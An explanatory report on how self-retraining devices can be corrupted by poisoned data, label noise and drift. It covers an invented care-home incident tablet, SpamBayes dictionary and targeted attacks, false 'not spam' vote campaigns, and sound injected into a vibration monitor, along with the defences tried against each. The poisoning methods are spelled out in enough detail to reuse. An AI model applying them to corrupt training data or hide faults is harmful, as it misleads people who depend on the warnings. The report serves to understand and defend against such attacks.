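# Devices That Retrain Themselves on Incident Reports: Data Poisoning, Label Noise and Distribution Drift

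## How a device learns from incident reports, and how bad data reach it

Machine-learning models learn their behaviour from examples. Developers usually collect the examples, train the model on powerful computers and then install finished copies wherever people will use them. Some devices can keep training after installation on records collected on site, such as falls and assaults that care-home staff enter on a tablet, or faults that a sensor on a machine logs automatically. This can fit a model to one building and the people in it, but it also means that a report someone forgets to file can change a safety warning.

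An *edge device* is a computer that runs a model where the data arise, often with a poor network connection. Examples include tablets, sensors and gateways, which link local equipment to a wider network. An *incident report* is a record, entered by a person or logged by a sensor, that an unwanted event happened at a given place and time. *Continual learning* means repeatedly updating a model on new data after deployment. *Local retraining* is continual learning on the same device or site that recorded the data.

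### The retraining loop

The loop begins with an event such as a resident's fall, which a carer may record correctly, record wrongly or not record at all. Software turns a report into the label "incident", meaning the answer the model should have given for that shift. It labels shifts with no report "no incident", although nobody recorded that nothing happened. The device then adjusts the model using the newly labelled shifts and any older data it has kept, and replaces the old version with the new one.

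From that point the new version determines when staff see a warning, and warnings change what staff do. Staff may bring in an extra carer and prevent a fall, or watch more closely and write more down. Either way, the warning changes next month's records. This is a *feedback loop*, in which a model's output changes which events happen or which ones people record, and so changes the model's later training data.

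*Continual Learning at the Edge* (García-Santaclara, Fernández-Castro and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype, built for a cheese factory in northern Spain, that contains most of this loop. Sensor readings from the production line go to a Raspberry Pi 4B, a cheap computer the size of a bank card, where a model predicts whether the cheese will reach the right hardness. A person supplies the true label, the device retrains, and the software restarts the prediction server with the new model. The team could not install the system in the plant, so they ran it on the real device with data from the factory. In 50 production runs, the alarm caught 17 of the 24 defective ones, a *recall* (the share of true incidents that the model catches) of 71%. It also sounded in 4 of the 26 good ones. Those figures come from a model trained on 317 labelled samples and are little guide to how it would perform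 after a year of operators' entries. In a cheese factory, unlike a care home, a laboratory also analyses the finished product and can settle what the label should have been.

The design logs scores for every version of the model, but its description of the swap doesn't include a minimum score for the new version, and nothing in the loop requires one. A designer can add a *validation gate*, a test that an updated model must pass before it replaces the current one. The natural choice for this test is a *reference set* of trusted labelled cases kept out of training. If an update turns out badly, *rollback* returns the device to an earlier version. Identifying the entries that caused the problem requires *provenance*, a record of who or what produced each entry and when.

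### Why train on the device, and why few do

In guidance that took effect in July 2026, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security lists the usual reasons for running models locally, at the edge: fast responses, less network traffic, data kept where the law or the owner requires, and continued operation when the connection drops. But according to the guidance, models are usually trained centrally, in the cloud or on an organisation's own premises, and then sent out to the devices.

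The case for local training depends on data changing after deployment. In *What changes after deployment?*, Pavan, Pezzarossa and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 70 works on learning in microcontrollers, the very small chips inside sensors and appliances. They observe that models trained beforehand on tidy datasets often do worse in the field because the data there look different. They exclude cases where nothing changes after deployment, because collecting more data and retraining centrally would then be more reliable. So local retraining makes sense for a care home only if its evenings differ from those in the original training data and something makes it hard to send the records out and get a better model back.

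Speed hardly matters here, though it dominates much of the engineering literature, because a warning about tonight's shift can wait several minutes. *Onboard Optimization and Learning* (Pavel, Hu and colleagues, 2025) cites delays of 200 to 300 milliseconds when a device must consult the cloud over a weak link, while road-safety uses need an answer within 10 to 100 milliseconds. Privacy and poor connectivity are better reasons to process reports on the device, but both have drawbacks. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security cautions that local processing does not guarantee privacy, and that offline operation can delay both security patches and oversight. Outsiders are therefore least able to see changes to a tablet's model when it retrains in a building without a reliable connection.

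Hardware is the other reason most training is still done centrally. A device that only runs a model passes each input through it once, in a forward pass. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how to change the model's internal numbers (its weights). According to *TrainDeeploy* (2026), each matrix multiplication in the forward pass requires two more in the backward pass, the chip must store intermediate results until the backward pass reaches them, and the arithmetic generally needs higher precision. *A Hardware-Aware Comprehensive Study of Edge Vision Deployment* (2026) reports that training raises peak memory by up to 6.9 times, which can be more than a sensor chip can hold. In the survey by Pavan and colleagues, the smallest devices have 8 kilobytes of working memory, and none of the continual-learning systems ran on that class of chip.

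Heat and memory will probably not stop anyone from building a tablet that retrains itself on incident reports. In *First-Order LoRA Training with Phone NPUs*, Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models, including a model with about four billion weights, on two recent phones, using labels supplied on the phone. Their system freezes the original weights and trains only small add-on matrices. The job takes hours, so it runs overnight, pauses when the battery gets too hot or the owner needs the phone, and resumes from the last saved step. A model of care-home shifts would be tiny by comparison, and would learn from a table with columns for time, place, staffing and outcome. In *On-device edge learning for IoT data streams*, Lourenço, Rodrigo and colleagues (2025) note that neural networks often do worse on such tables than collections of decision trees, which also need less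 memory to train.

Pavan and colleagues conclude that a shortage of labelled data often prevents laboratory methods from working in real deployments, because researchers developing these methods assume they will have enough labels. They also describe a testing problem that better hardware will not solve. The model that will eventually run on the device does not exist yet when developers test the system, so they can only test the learning procedure on a simulated stream of data and hope that the real stream resembles it.

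### Forgetting, and the replay buffer

Retraining can do harm even when every new label is correct. A neural network stores what it has learned in one shared set of weights, and training on new cases alone overwrites the weights that handled the old ones. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. The common remedy is a replay buffer, a store of old examples that the device mixes with the new ones at each update. Davalas, Michail and colleagues (2026), in *Online Continual Learning in Edge-Cloud Applications*, measured the effects of both on simulated streams of traffic-sign images. Each label was a driver's reaction (stop, slow down or carry on), and the driver was right 95% of the time. The model began at 95.3% accuracy on the original kind of data. Training only on new samples lowered average accuracy to 81.2%, while replaying old examples kept it at 95.8%. The same team saw no forgetting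 in a simpler task, spotting malaria in images of cells.

In the traffic-sign test, replay preserved what the model had already learned but added little. Accuracy on the incoming images started at 71%, fell to 62% after training on new samples alone, and was 70% with replay of randomly chosen samples. The best result, 79%, came from a version that picked out unfamiliar images, sent them to an expert for labelling and trained on more data, so the expert's labels account for part of the gain.

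In the most common scheme, as Lourenço and colleagues describe it, each new example admitted to a full buffer overwrites one picked at random. The buffer comes to hold examples in roughly the same proportions as the stream, so it contains few incidents if they are rare in the stream. If incidents happen on one shift in ten, a 40-shift buffer holds about four shifts with incidents, unless the designer reserves room for each class. The device also reuses any false entry in the buffer at every retraining until another example overwrites it.

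### A worked example: the care-home tablet

In this invented example, a care-home tablet has logged 4 incidents in 40 evening shifts. Its simple model divides incidents by shifts, which gives a rate of 10%, and shows a warning whenever the rate is above 8%. The true long-run rate is also 10%.

| What happens | Incidents in the log | Estimate | Warning | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every entry is complete and correct | 4 in 40 | 10% | On | 10% |
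| Two incidents go unrecorded | 2 in 40 | 5% | Off | 10% |
| Someone adds six extra shifts, falsely logged as incidents | 10 in 46 | about 22% | On | 10% |
| Someone adds ten extra shifts, falsely logged as quiet | 4 in 50 | 8% | Off | 10% |
| New residents double the true rate, and 40 more shifts bring 8 incidents | 12 in 80 | 15% | On | 20% |

A single missing report lowers the estimate to 3 in 40, or 7.5%, and the warning stops. Chance alone can also stop it. If shifts are independent and the true rate is 10%, a complete log of 40 shifts will contain three incidents or fewer about 42% of the time. A longer record would reduce this chance variation but make the tablet slower to respond to new residents, and no record length avoids both problems. In the last row, the pooled estimate is still 15% after 40 shifts at the doubled rate, and it takes 160 such shifts to reach 18%. Using only the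 latest 40 shifts would give 20% straight away, but the estimate would then fluctuate with every quiet week.

The device can also stop giving a warning because the warning worked. If the risk of an incident is still 10% per shift, but staff respond to the warning by adding a carer who prevents half the incidents, the next 40 shifts have 2 incidents instead of 4. The pooled rate falls to 6 in 80, or 7.5%, and the warning disappears, although the risk on an evening without the extra carer is still 10%.

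### What attackers, careless users and newcomers can change

*Data poisoning* means deliberately placing data in a training set so that the resulting model makes the errors an attacker wants. On the invented tablet, this requires no programming and no access to the model file. Someone who can only add entries can raise the estimate with false incidents or lower it with false quiet shifts. False quiet shifts are harder to notice because nobody investigates a quiet evening. Someone who can edit entries can also delete an incident, or move it from the evening to the night shift, which lowers the evening estimate and raises the night one. If the model also took in room numbers, for example, an attacker could try to create a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour learned from poisoned data that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. The warning would then work everywhere except in one room, and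 overall accuracy would barely change.

Careless users also introduce errors into the same fields. These errors are *label noise*, training labels that are wrong through error or ambiguity, without intent to harm. A user may record a near miss as a fall, or record a fall under the shift when someone found the resident instead of the shift when it happened. Timing also causes errors. Lourenço and colleagues point out that a label can be correct when the system requests it but out of date by the time it arrives. Random mistakes in both directions may partly cancel out, but omissions all bias the data in the same direction.

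Those omissions are *under-reporting*. Nobody records the incidents, so the model is trained as if they had not happened. HHS OIG's *Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury* (2025), a study by the inspector general of the US health department, examined falls that had put residents covered by Medicare, the federal insurance scheme, in hospital with a major injury. The homes had left 43% of these falls out of the resident assessments where they were required to report them. If a tablet's log had the same gap, a true rate of 10% would show up as 5.7%, and the true rate would have to pass 14% before the warning came on. The comparison is loose, because those assessments feed public quality ratings and so give homes a reason not to report falls that may not apply to an internal log. Another finding applies more directly. Homes with the lowest published fall rates were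 the least likely to report the falls that HHS OIG examined, so a low rate was often a sign of poor reporting. A device that retrained on such records would issue the fewest warnings in some of the homes that most needed them.

A changing population can make a device's predictions less accurate even when every report is correct. *Distribution drift* is a change over time in the cases a model meets, or in how those cases relate to outcomes. *Drift Happens* (Holzinger and Colletti, 2026) describes three forms. In covariate shift, the mix of cases changes but the risk for each kind of case does not, as when the home admits more residents with dementia, who fall as often as such residents did before. Label shift is a change in the overall incident rate. Concept drift is a change in the relation between cases and outcomes, as when a new sedative makes the same residents, on the same corridor at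 the same hour, more likely to fall than they were last year. The three forms rarely occur separately.

Which kind of drift a device can detect depends on what its designers chose to record. The invented tablet could not tell the two kinds apart, because its only input is that the shift was an evening one. An influx of frailer residents and a dangerous new sedative would both appear as a higher count. A device that also recorded who lived in the home could detect the influx as a change in the cases.

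A change in the incident rate alone can look like a fault in the model. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) notes that accuracy, precision and similar scores depend on how common the event is. They therefore move when the rate changes, and automatic drift detectors that monitor them can raise an alarm over a model that works as well as before. Suppose a model catches 80% of incidents and warns wrongly on 10% of quiet shifts. Its warnings are right 47% of the time when incidents occur on one shift in ten and 67% of the time when they occur on one in five, although its recall is 80% in both cases.

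Deliberately false reports and real change can also produce nearly the same estimate. In the invented example, six false entries brought the estimate to 22%, while forty honestly reported shifts with the new residents, taken alone, give 20%. A rule that discards sudden jumps as suspicious would also discard the accurate reports about the new residents.

### How much field evidence exists

There appears to be no published field study of a device that retrains itself on incident reports entered by people. The applications that Pavan and colleagues list include spoken keywords, hand gestures, fan monitoring, sensor calibration and brain-machine interfaces, none of which involves a person entering incidents. Their survey covers only microcontrollers, so it would have excluded a tablet system. In patient safety, the 2025 systematic review *Artificial intelligence in healthcare* found that research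 on incident reporting mostly sorts reports into categories or searches clinical documents for unreported events. Neither task involves a device updating itself.

*Federated Learning for Violence Incident Prediction in a Simulated Cross-institutional Psychiatric Setting* (Borger, Mosteiro and colleagues, 2022) is the closest study on the data side. It used incidents entered by staff but simulated the separate institutions. The closest on the device side is the cheese prototype, which used a real computer and real factory data but was not run in a factory. The cases ahead, from a spam filter and a vibration monitor to crime forecasts and hospital risk models, each share only part of the care-home tablet's setup. Some have human-entered labels but no local device, and others have a local device but no incident reports. How far a result carries over to the tablet depends on which part the case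 shares.

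## A spam filter poisoned by the mail it trained on

Since the early 2000s, email filters have learned from mail that users label. SpamBayes, a free filter with more than 700,000 downloads by 2008, is among the simplest. It counts how many spam and how many legitimate messages contain each word, much as the invented care-home tablet counts incidents and shifts. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) shows how an outsider could ruin such a filter just by sending it email, and measures the damage.

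In the paper's scenario, an organisation filters everyone's mail with one copy of SpamBayes and retrains it periodically, perhaps weekly, on all the mail its staff received. The attacker can write any message body but has little control over the headers, and every attack message enters training with the correct label, "spam". The attacker therefore has less power than someone with a login to the tablet, who could also choose the label.

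The team used an archive of 92,189 emails, based on the mail of the energy company Enron with spam mixed in. They assembled inboxes from it, added attack messages, trained the filter and tested it on held-back messages. They did not simulate the weekly cycle, so the results show what one poisoned retraining can do but not how the damage would build up or fade over months.

### How the filter scores a word

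For each word, SpamBayes first calculates a raw score:

score = (H × s) / (H × s + S × h)

S and H are the numbers of spam and legitimate messages in the training set, and s and h are the numbers of each that contain the word. A word found only in legitimate mail scores 0, and a word found only in spam scores 1.

Suppose the training set holds 5,000 legitimate messages and 5,000 spam messages, and the word "meeting" appears in 500 of the legitimate ones and 50 of the spam. The word's score is 250,000 / 2,750,000, or about 0.09, which makes it good evidence that a message is legitimate. An attacker then sends 101 messages containing "meeting", and they are added to the training set as spam. The set now has 5,101 spam messages, 151 of which contain the word. Its score rises to 755,000 / 3,305,500, or about 0.23, so it is still evidence that a message is legitimate, but weaker evidence than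 before.

Rare words move much further, as these invented counts show:

| Word | Legitimate messages containing it | Spam messages containing it | Score before | Score after 101 attack messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "please" | 2,500 | 2,500 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| "meeting" | 500 | 50 | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| "turbine" | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.95 |

SpamBayes limits how much it infers from a handful of messages by pulling the score of a rarely seen word towards a preset value, so "turbine" would really start a little above 0. But the pull weakens as more messages contain the word, and the attack adds 101 such messages.

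The filter judges a new message by up to 150 of its words, choosing those with scores furthest from 0.5 and ignoring any between 0.4 and 0.6. It combines their scores into one number between 0 and 1 using Fisher's method, a standard way of pooling independent statistical tests. By default, it labels a message legitimate at or below 0.15, spam above 0.9, and "unsure" in between. Because the filter scores each word separately, adding a word to an attack message never weakens the effect of the others. An attacker who knows nothing about the victim's mail therefore does best by including every possible word.

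### Attacking all mail at once

The indiscriminate attack does almost that. Each message contains a whole dictionary, either 98,568 words from a spelling checker called Aspell or the 90,000 most frequent words in postings to Usenet, an old network of discussion groups. The spammer gains if so much real mail lands in the spam folder that the user gives up on the filter and sees the advertisements again.

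The Usenet version made SpamBayes misclassify 36% of legitimate mail with 101 attack messages in a training set of about 10,000. It did more harm than the spelling dictionary because it included the slang and misspellings that people use in real email.

Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that the 1% figure makes the attack look smaller than it was. When attack messages made up 2% of the mail, the Usenet version contained about 6.4 times as many words as all the original messages, so each attack message was some 300 times as long as an average original message. In *interesting paper*, a post to the SpamBayes mailing list, Mason (2008) suggested limiting how many words the filter learns from any one message.

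A follow-up, *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010), repeated the attack on smaller inboxes of about 1,000 messages, again with 1% contamination, or about ten attack messages.

| Attack | Legitimate mail classified correctly | Legitimate mail marked "unsure" | Legitimate mail marked spam | Spam caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 2.5% | 0% | 80% |
| Aspell dictionary | 66% | 23% | 12% | 98% |
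| Usenet words | 47% | 29% | 24% | 99% |
| Every possible word | 4.6% | 12% | 83% | 100% |

The last column shows that the poisoned filters caught more spam than the clean one, because they had become more likely to label any message as spam. A validation gate that checked only recall would have approved all three. On a care-home tablet, a model that warned every evening would pass the same check because it would never miss an incident.

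### Attacking one message

A targeted attack does not affect most mail. In an example from Nelson and colleagues, a dishonest contractor wants to stop a customer from receiving a rival's bid. The contractor sends the customer spam containing words the bid will probably use, such as the names of the rival company, its products and its employees. The filter learns to associate those words with spam and filters out the bid when it arrives.

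The attack can work even when the attacker knows only part of the target message. The team chose 20 legitimate emails as targets and added 300 attack messages to an inbox of 5,000. When the attacker had guessed only 30% of a target's words, the filter changed its classification of the target 60% of the time. With 100 attack messages and half the words guessed, it misclassified the target 32% of the time. Partial guesses work because the attack greatly raises the scores of the words it includes and only slightly lowers the scores of the others.

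When the attack changed an email's classification, the new label was often "unsure" rather than "spam". In the follow-up's smaller inboxes, an attacker who guessed 30% of the words pushed 65% of target emails into "unsure" and only 5% into "spam". An attacker who knew every word got 86% marked as spam. The harm from an "unsure" label depends on the email program, since some programs put these emails in a separate folder and others leave them in the inbox.

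Poisoning can also get spam into the inbox, an attack that Nelson and colleagues (2009) added in *Misleading Learners*. Barreno and colleagues illustrate how this could work with a sales pitch for watches. The attacker rearranges the pitch's words into the harmless "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" and sends that first. A filter that only counts words cannot tell the two apart, so if it learns the harmless version as legitimate mail, it is more likely to let the real pitch through. Again, the attack does not require anyone to mislabel a message.

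### Rejecting messages that make the filter worse

Nelson and colleagues proposed a defence, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), that tests each message before the filter learns from it. The defender trains one small filter without the message and another with it, runs both on a validation sample of labelled mail, and compares their errors. The defender repeats this with several random samples and discards the message if, on average, it makes the filter clearly worse.

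In the first test, the small filters trained on 20 messages and the validation samples held 50. The training set was kept small so that a single message would have a visible effect, since one among 10,000 would change almost nothing. Each dictionary-attack message reduced the number of legitimate messages the filter classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, while ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4. A cut-off between those two numbers caught every attack message and flagged none of the 120 ordinary spam messages.

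In the larger test by Barreno and colleagues, RONI again rejected every dictionary-attack message, but this time it also rejected 2.8% of the legitimate mail and 3.1% of the ordinary spam. This did surprisingly little harm. With no attack under way, the share of legitimate mail that the filter classified correctly fell from 97% to 95%, while the share of spam it caught rose from 80% to 87%, apparently because some of the rejected non-attack messages had been making the filter less accurate.

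RONI mostly failed against targeted attacks because it checks for damage using a validation sample, and the future message under attack may resemble nothing in that sample. It removed 7% of the attack messages when the attacker had guessed a tenth of the target's words, and 25% when the attacker knew them all. Even then, only 21% of the targets got through as legitimate mail.

RONI made training roughly a hundred times slower. That hardly matters for a count over 40 shifts, but it would matter for a phone that already needs all night to fine-tune a language model. More seriously, RONI may reject the first examples of a new kind of spam, even if correctly labelled, because they look more like the legitimate mail already in the training data. Honest reports about the care home's new residents could be rejected for the same reason. Later experiments on data streams show how well any detector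 can distinguish poisoned data from real change.

Testing entries one by one can also miss false entries that change predictions only in combination. The invented tablet had 4 incidents in 40 shifts and warned when the rate was above 8%. One falsely quiet shift lowers the rate to 4 in 41, or 9.8%. The warning stays on, so the entry changes no predictions and RONI would accept it. Eight more false entries pass in the same way. The tenth brings the rate to exactly 8% and switches the warning off, so RONI might reject it. But RONI would be just as likely to reject an honest report of a quiet shift that arrived tenth.

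The team also tried leaving the poisoned messages in and moving the cut-offs. A dictionary attack raises the scores of both spam and legitimate mail, so spam may still score higher than legitimate mail. In this dynamic-threshold defence, the software trains a filter on half of the available mail, scores the other half and uses the results to set new boundaries for "legitimate", "unsure" and "spam". With this defence, SpamBayes never marked legitimate mail as spam at any attack strength tested, although it marked a moderate amount as "unsure". However, it also marked nearly all the real spam as "unsure", even when attack messages were just 1% of the inbox, so users would have to sort out the spam by hand.

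### Campaigns through the report buttons

Mason had not seen spammers use a similar attack in the four years since an earlier report described it. In the campaigns that mail companies and researchers have documented, attackers used the more direct method of sending ordinary spam and supplying false labels for it.

They could do so because large mail services learn from their users' clicks. In *The War Against Spam*, the Google engineers Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen explain that Gmail used the "Report Spam" and "Not Spam" buttons both to rate senders and to train its filtering rules. They also describe the problem of missing reports. Many users rarely or never press either button, so if fewer than half the recipients report a new kind of spam, most copies could enter training as legitimate mail. The tablet makes the same mistake when it treats a shift with no report as a quiet shift. Google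 had some ways to compensate, including rules of thumb for choosing training messages and methods that learn from unlabelled mail, but it also had millions of messages a day to work with.

In June 2010 Microsoft sued a group of alleged spammers over Hotmail, its free mail service. The company alleged that they had opened millions of accounts and hired people to mark spam as legitimate (Scarrow, 2010, *Using All the Tools at Our Disposal to Stop Spam Scams*). According to Microsoft (2010), the spammers appeared to mail their own accounts, have people open the junk folders and click "Not Spam" in bulk, and send the same material to everyone else once the filter had learned to accept it. An associate of the main defendant also pointed to the messages marked "Not Spam" as proof that the mail wasn't spam (Virus Bulletin, 2010), so the false labels served as evidence as well as training data.

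Spammers can also get votes by hijacking existing accounts instead of creating new ones. Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011), in *Spam or ham?*, studied four months of votes at a large web mail provider and found spammers using software to cast "not spam" votes from hijacked accounts. The team's detection method identified 1.1 million accounts as potentially compromised, with a false-positive rate of 0.17%. A hijacked account belongs to a real person and may have years of normal use behind it. Provenance that records only the account behind an entry would therefore identify the wrong person, as it would on a tablet that stays logged in under one carer's name all evening.

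These attacks continued, and *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) reported at least four large attempts to skew Gmail's filter with "not spam" reports between late November 2017 and early 2018. A milder version became a commercial product called email warmup, which marketers use to improve a new account's standing before they send sales mail. One vendor, Warmup Inbox, promises in *New Gmail Update* that all its warmup emails will be marked as non-spam. Another vendor, GMass, had more than 80,000 accounts in its warmup system when it announced that it would close the system at the end of January 2023. Google had threatened to cut off GMass's access to Gmail. GMass's customers mostly wanted their sales messages read, and probably few of them thought they were poisoning a model.

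There is less evidence of people using "report spam" to block someone else's legitimate mail. Bursztein warns that attackers will turn any feedback system against legitimate users, but his clearest example is a flood of one-star ratings for CNN's app. The opportunity does exist. *Gmail is making it a little harder for you to ignore political fundraising emails* (Horne, 2026) describes a Gmail programme that exempts approved political senders from the usual filtering as long as their spam rate stays below 0.3%. If that rate counts users' reports, three complaints per thousand messages would be enough to reach the limit. Warmup Inbox calculates that a small sender, with 100 emails each working day, reaches 0.2% with a single complaint in a week. A single report would also weigh heavily in a care home with only 40 logged shifts.

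To limit such abuse, Bursztein recommends capping how much of the training data can come from any one user or small group. Attenberg, Weinberger and colleagues (2009), in *Collaborative spam filtering with the hashing trick*, tried adding a personal filter for each user to a shared one. If someone labels mail strangely, the personal filter absorbs most of the effect, and the shared filter stays closer to what everyone else means by spam. On 3.2 million real emails, this left about 30% less spam in inboxes than a shared filter alone. Given enough memory, it also did better in simulations where 20% or 40% of users were malicious. But those simulated users chose labels at random, while the accounts in the Hotmail case allegedly all pushed the filter the same way.

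Neither remedy suits a device that learns from a single building. A cap on each person's share works when there are thousands of reporters, but in a care home one night carer may write most of the night reports, and a cap would discard them. Attenberg and colleagues also found that personal filters with no shared part performed very badly for many users because they had too little data. A tablet that retrains only on its own log has much the same problem.

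### What carries over to incident reports

The button campaigns correspond to false entries on the tablet, where the label is wrong. The SpamBayes experiments show a less obvious danger, because every label was correct and the content of the messages damaged the filter. Checking whether each reported incident happened would not stop this kind of attack.

Suppose the tablet in a care home also records which residents were in the lounge and scores each name with the same formula SpamBayes uses for words. In 40 shifts with 4 incidents, one resident's name appears in 1 incident report and in 9 of the 36 quiet-shift records. The score is (36 × 1) / (36 × 1 + 4 × 9), or 0.5, which makes the name uninformative. Now someone adds the name to the other three incident reports. All four incidents are real and nobody has added or removed an entry, but the score rises to (36 × 4) / (36 × 4 + 4 × 9), or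 0.8, so the tablet will start to treat this resident's presence as a sign of trouble.

It could also happen by accident. If the form fills in the tablet's location by default and busy staff don't change it, real falls from all over the building will make the nurses' station look dangerous.

The original invented tablet, which only counts incidents and shifts, is immune to this because its entries have no other content. Each extra field makes the model more useful but can also carry misleading content. A form with fixed choices and short text boxes would prevent anything like the dictionary attack, since nobody could paste 90,000 words into it. It would do little against a targeted attack, which in this example took three small edits. Catching those edits with a reference set would require trusted cases involving that resident, and a home with four incidents in 40 shifts may not have any.

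## A factory vibration monitor that learned to accept a fault

An unbalanced or worn machine vibrates differently from a healthy one, so factories attach accelerometers, which measure movement, to motors and fans to catch faults early. Some of these monitors learn on site what normal vibration looks like, without human reports or labels that an attacker could falsify. Ino, Yoshida and colleagues (2024), in *Data Poisoning Attack against Neural Network-Based On-Device Learning Anomaly Detector*, poisoned such a monitor by playing sound at its sensor.

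As in the SpamBayes attack, the labels were correct. The monitor treats everything it records during training as normal, and the machine was running normally, but the readings were false.

### How the monitor learns one machine

Monitors learn on site because the surroundings affect the readings. In *Addressing Gap between Training Data and Deployed Environment by On-Device Learning*, Sunaga, Kondo and Matsutani (2022) trained detectors on a cooling fan in a quiet office, then tested them in a noisy spot beside a ventilation fan. The detectors failed to recognise the cooling fan's top speed as normal, but one trained in the noisy spot succeeded.

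Their detector is an autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild its input after compressing it through a narrow middle layer. In the version that Ino and colleagues attacked, the input is 800 numbers describing the vibration at different frequencies, and the middle layer has 10 nodes. Such a small network can rebuild only patterns similar to those it trained on. The monitor reports a fault if the difference between the input and the rebuilt version exceeds a threshold.

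Many networks train on batches of stored examples. This one takes a single reading, adjusts its weights and discards the reading:

new weights = old weights + gain × (reading − rebuilt reading)

The gain depends on the earlier readings and generally shrinks as they accumulate. Only the weights after the middle layer change, and those before it keep their random starting values. The method needs very little memory, but it leaves no readings to inspect later. To undo the effect of a bad reading, the owner would have to restore an earlier copy of the weights or retrain the monitor.

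One network this small cannot easily learn several normal patterns, such as the three speeds of a fan, so Sunaga and colleagues ran several autoencoders side by side as sub-models. For each reading, the monitor compares the lowest reconstruction error among the sub-models with the threshold. A vibration passes as normal if any one sub-model can reconstruct it well enough.

Similar monitors are already on sale. The chips in ROHM's *Solist-AI* range learn a machine's vibration at installation and raise an alert if it later changes too much. According to EDACafe's *ROHM Develops Ultra-Low-Power, On-Device Learning Edge AI Chip*, the company's prototype used an algorithm by Hiroki Matsutani, who also co-wrote the attack study. Ino and colleagues did not attack a ROHM chip.

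### How it detects a new normal

Either a user or an automatic drift test can trigger the monitor to learn a new pattern. In the design by Sunaga and colleagues, a user can press a "train" button to declare the current vibration normal. Yamada and Matsutani (2022), in *A Sequential Concept Drift Detection Method for On-Device Learning*, made a drift test small enough for a chip with 264 kilobytes of memory.

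In the version Ino and colleagues used, the monitor keeps the average of its training readings and a running average of later readings. It divides the distance between the two averages by the distance from the training average to the last training reading. When the result passes a threshold, which the team set at 2, the monitor creates a new sub-model and trains it on the incoming readings.

To simplify, suppose each reading is a single number. The training average is 10 and the last training reading is 11, so one unit is 1. The next 20 readings average 11. Then the vibration jumps to 15. After six readings at 15, the running average is 11.92, still within 2 units of the training average. The seventh brings it to 12.04, and the monitor starts a new sub-model. If the jump had come after 200 readings instead of 20, the monitor would have needed 67 readings at 15. Giving recent readings more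 weight, an option Yamada and Matsutani mention, would shorten the delay.

This calculation does not account for the cause of the change, so a new speed setting, a cracked blade and a false signal have the same effect if they move the average equally far.

Yamada and Matsutani tried their drift test on recordings of cooling fans, where the drift to be detected was the vibration of fans with holes in a blade or a chipped edge. Sunaga and colleagues used the same collection of recordings but treated the damaged blades as faults for the monitor to report. A monitor that retrained whenever the drift test detected a change could therefore learn to treat a broken blade's vibration as normal, even without an attacker.

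Requiring the change to last longer helps only with brief disturbances. When Yamada and Matsutani made a chipped blade's vibration appear for 50 readings, a test that examined 150 readings at a time did not flag it, while one that examined 50 did. But the longer test took 160 readings to detect a lasting change, compared with 60 for the shorter one.

As another safeguard, the monitor in the attack study adds sub-models only during a training phase that the user starts. The user runs the machine in each of its normal modes and then switches the monitor to detection. But the user does not have to supervise the training, and in the scenario Ino and colleagues describe, the user checks neither the readings nor what the monitor has learned.

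### Two fans and a speaker

The team glued two identical cooling fans together, one above the other, and mounted one accelerometer on top to pick up vibrations from both. They unbalanced the upper fan by attaching a weight to one blade. Running only the lower fan represented a healthy machine, and running only the upper fan represented a faulty one.

In the first run, which had no attack, the monitor trained on the balanced fan, then correctly classified that fan as normal and the weighted one as abnormal.

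In the second run, the monitor again trained on the balanced fan, but the team played sound at the accelerometer partway through. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues explain in *SoK* (2025) that the tiny moving parts in these sensors resonate at certain frequencies, so sound can produce false readings. The team chose sound that made the balanced fan's readings resemble those of the weighted fan. The distance between the averages passed the threshold, so the monitor trained a second sub-model on the false readings. The team then switched the sound off.

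The monitor still used its first sub-model to classify the balanced fan as normal. When the weighted fan ran, the second sub-model reconstructed the fan's vibration well enough to keep the error below the threshold, so the monitor classified the fault as normal too.

The experiment shows that the attack can work, but it gives no success rate. The team tested one kind of fault on one rig and set the threshold for reporting a fault by hand. The attacker had to know the fault's vibration pattern in advance and have a speaker near the sensor. The sound was audible, although the team expects inaudible sound to work too. A monitor poisoned this way would probably still report faults with different vibration patterns.

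The detector ran on a PC rather than a small device. This is probably the least important limitation, because Sunaga and colleagues had already run four sub-models on a Raspberry Pi Pico, a very cheap circuit board. By their formula, two sub-models the size of those in the attack experiment would use less than 100 of the board's 264 kilobytes of memory.

### Why adaptation was the way in

A monitor can be poisoned even without a drift test. In *A Feasibility Study of Data Poisoning against On-device Learning Edge AI* (2024), the same team had already poisoned a simpler monitor with one model and no drift test. But when a single model learns from false readings, the same weights that encode the true ones change, and the monitor might start to misjudge healthy vibration. If a separate sub-model learns the false readings, the original stays as it was, so the monitor keeps working on a healthy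 machine and its owner has no reason to suspect anything.

The rule for combining sub-models also helps the attacker. The monitor uses the lowest error from any sub-model, so adding one can never increase the error on a reading. Each addition can therefore widen the range of vibrations that the monitor accepts, but never narrow it.

Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2020), in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, tried the opposite rule, in which two detectors run in parallel and either can raise the alarm. In a test on artificial signals, the attacker needed 62 poisoned samples to get a large false reading past both detectors, compared with 8 and 5 for the two detectors on their own. That rule would not suit sub-models that are each trained on one fan speed, because running the fan at any speed would set off the alarms of the sub-models trained on the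 others.

Kravchik and colleagues also assumed that the detectors retrain only on data that raise no alarm. Such a detector would discard a sudden jump like the one that produced a new sub-model in the fan experiment, so the attacker has to change the readings gradually. The team simulated such an attack using recordings from a small research water-treatment plant. The simulated attacker knew everything about the detector and controlled one water-level sensor. Even when the detector examined the longest stretches of data tested, the attacker got six of seven planned attacks past it, using between 5 and 39 poisoned samples. Earlier that year, in *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020), Kravchik and Shabtai had found that a similar detector resisted all ten attacks they tried.

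Training only on unsurprising data would also exclude readings from a fan's new speed setting, the kind of change that sub-models are meant to handle.

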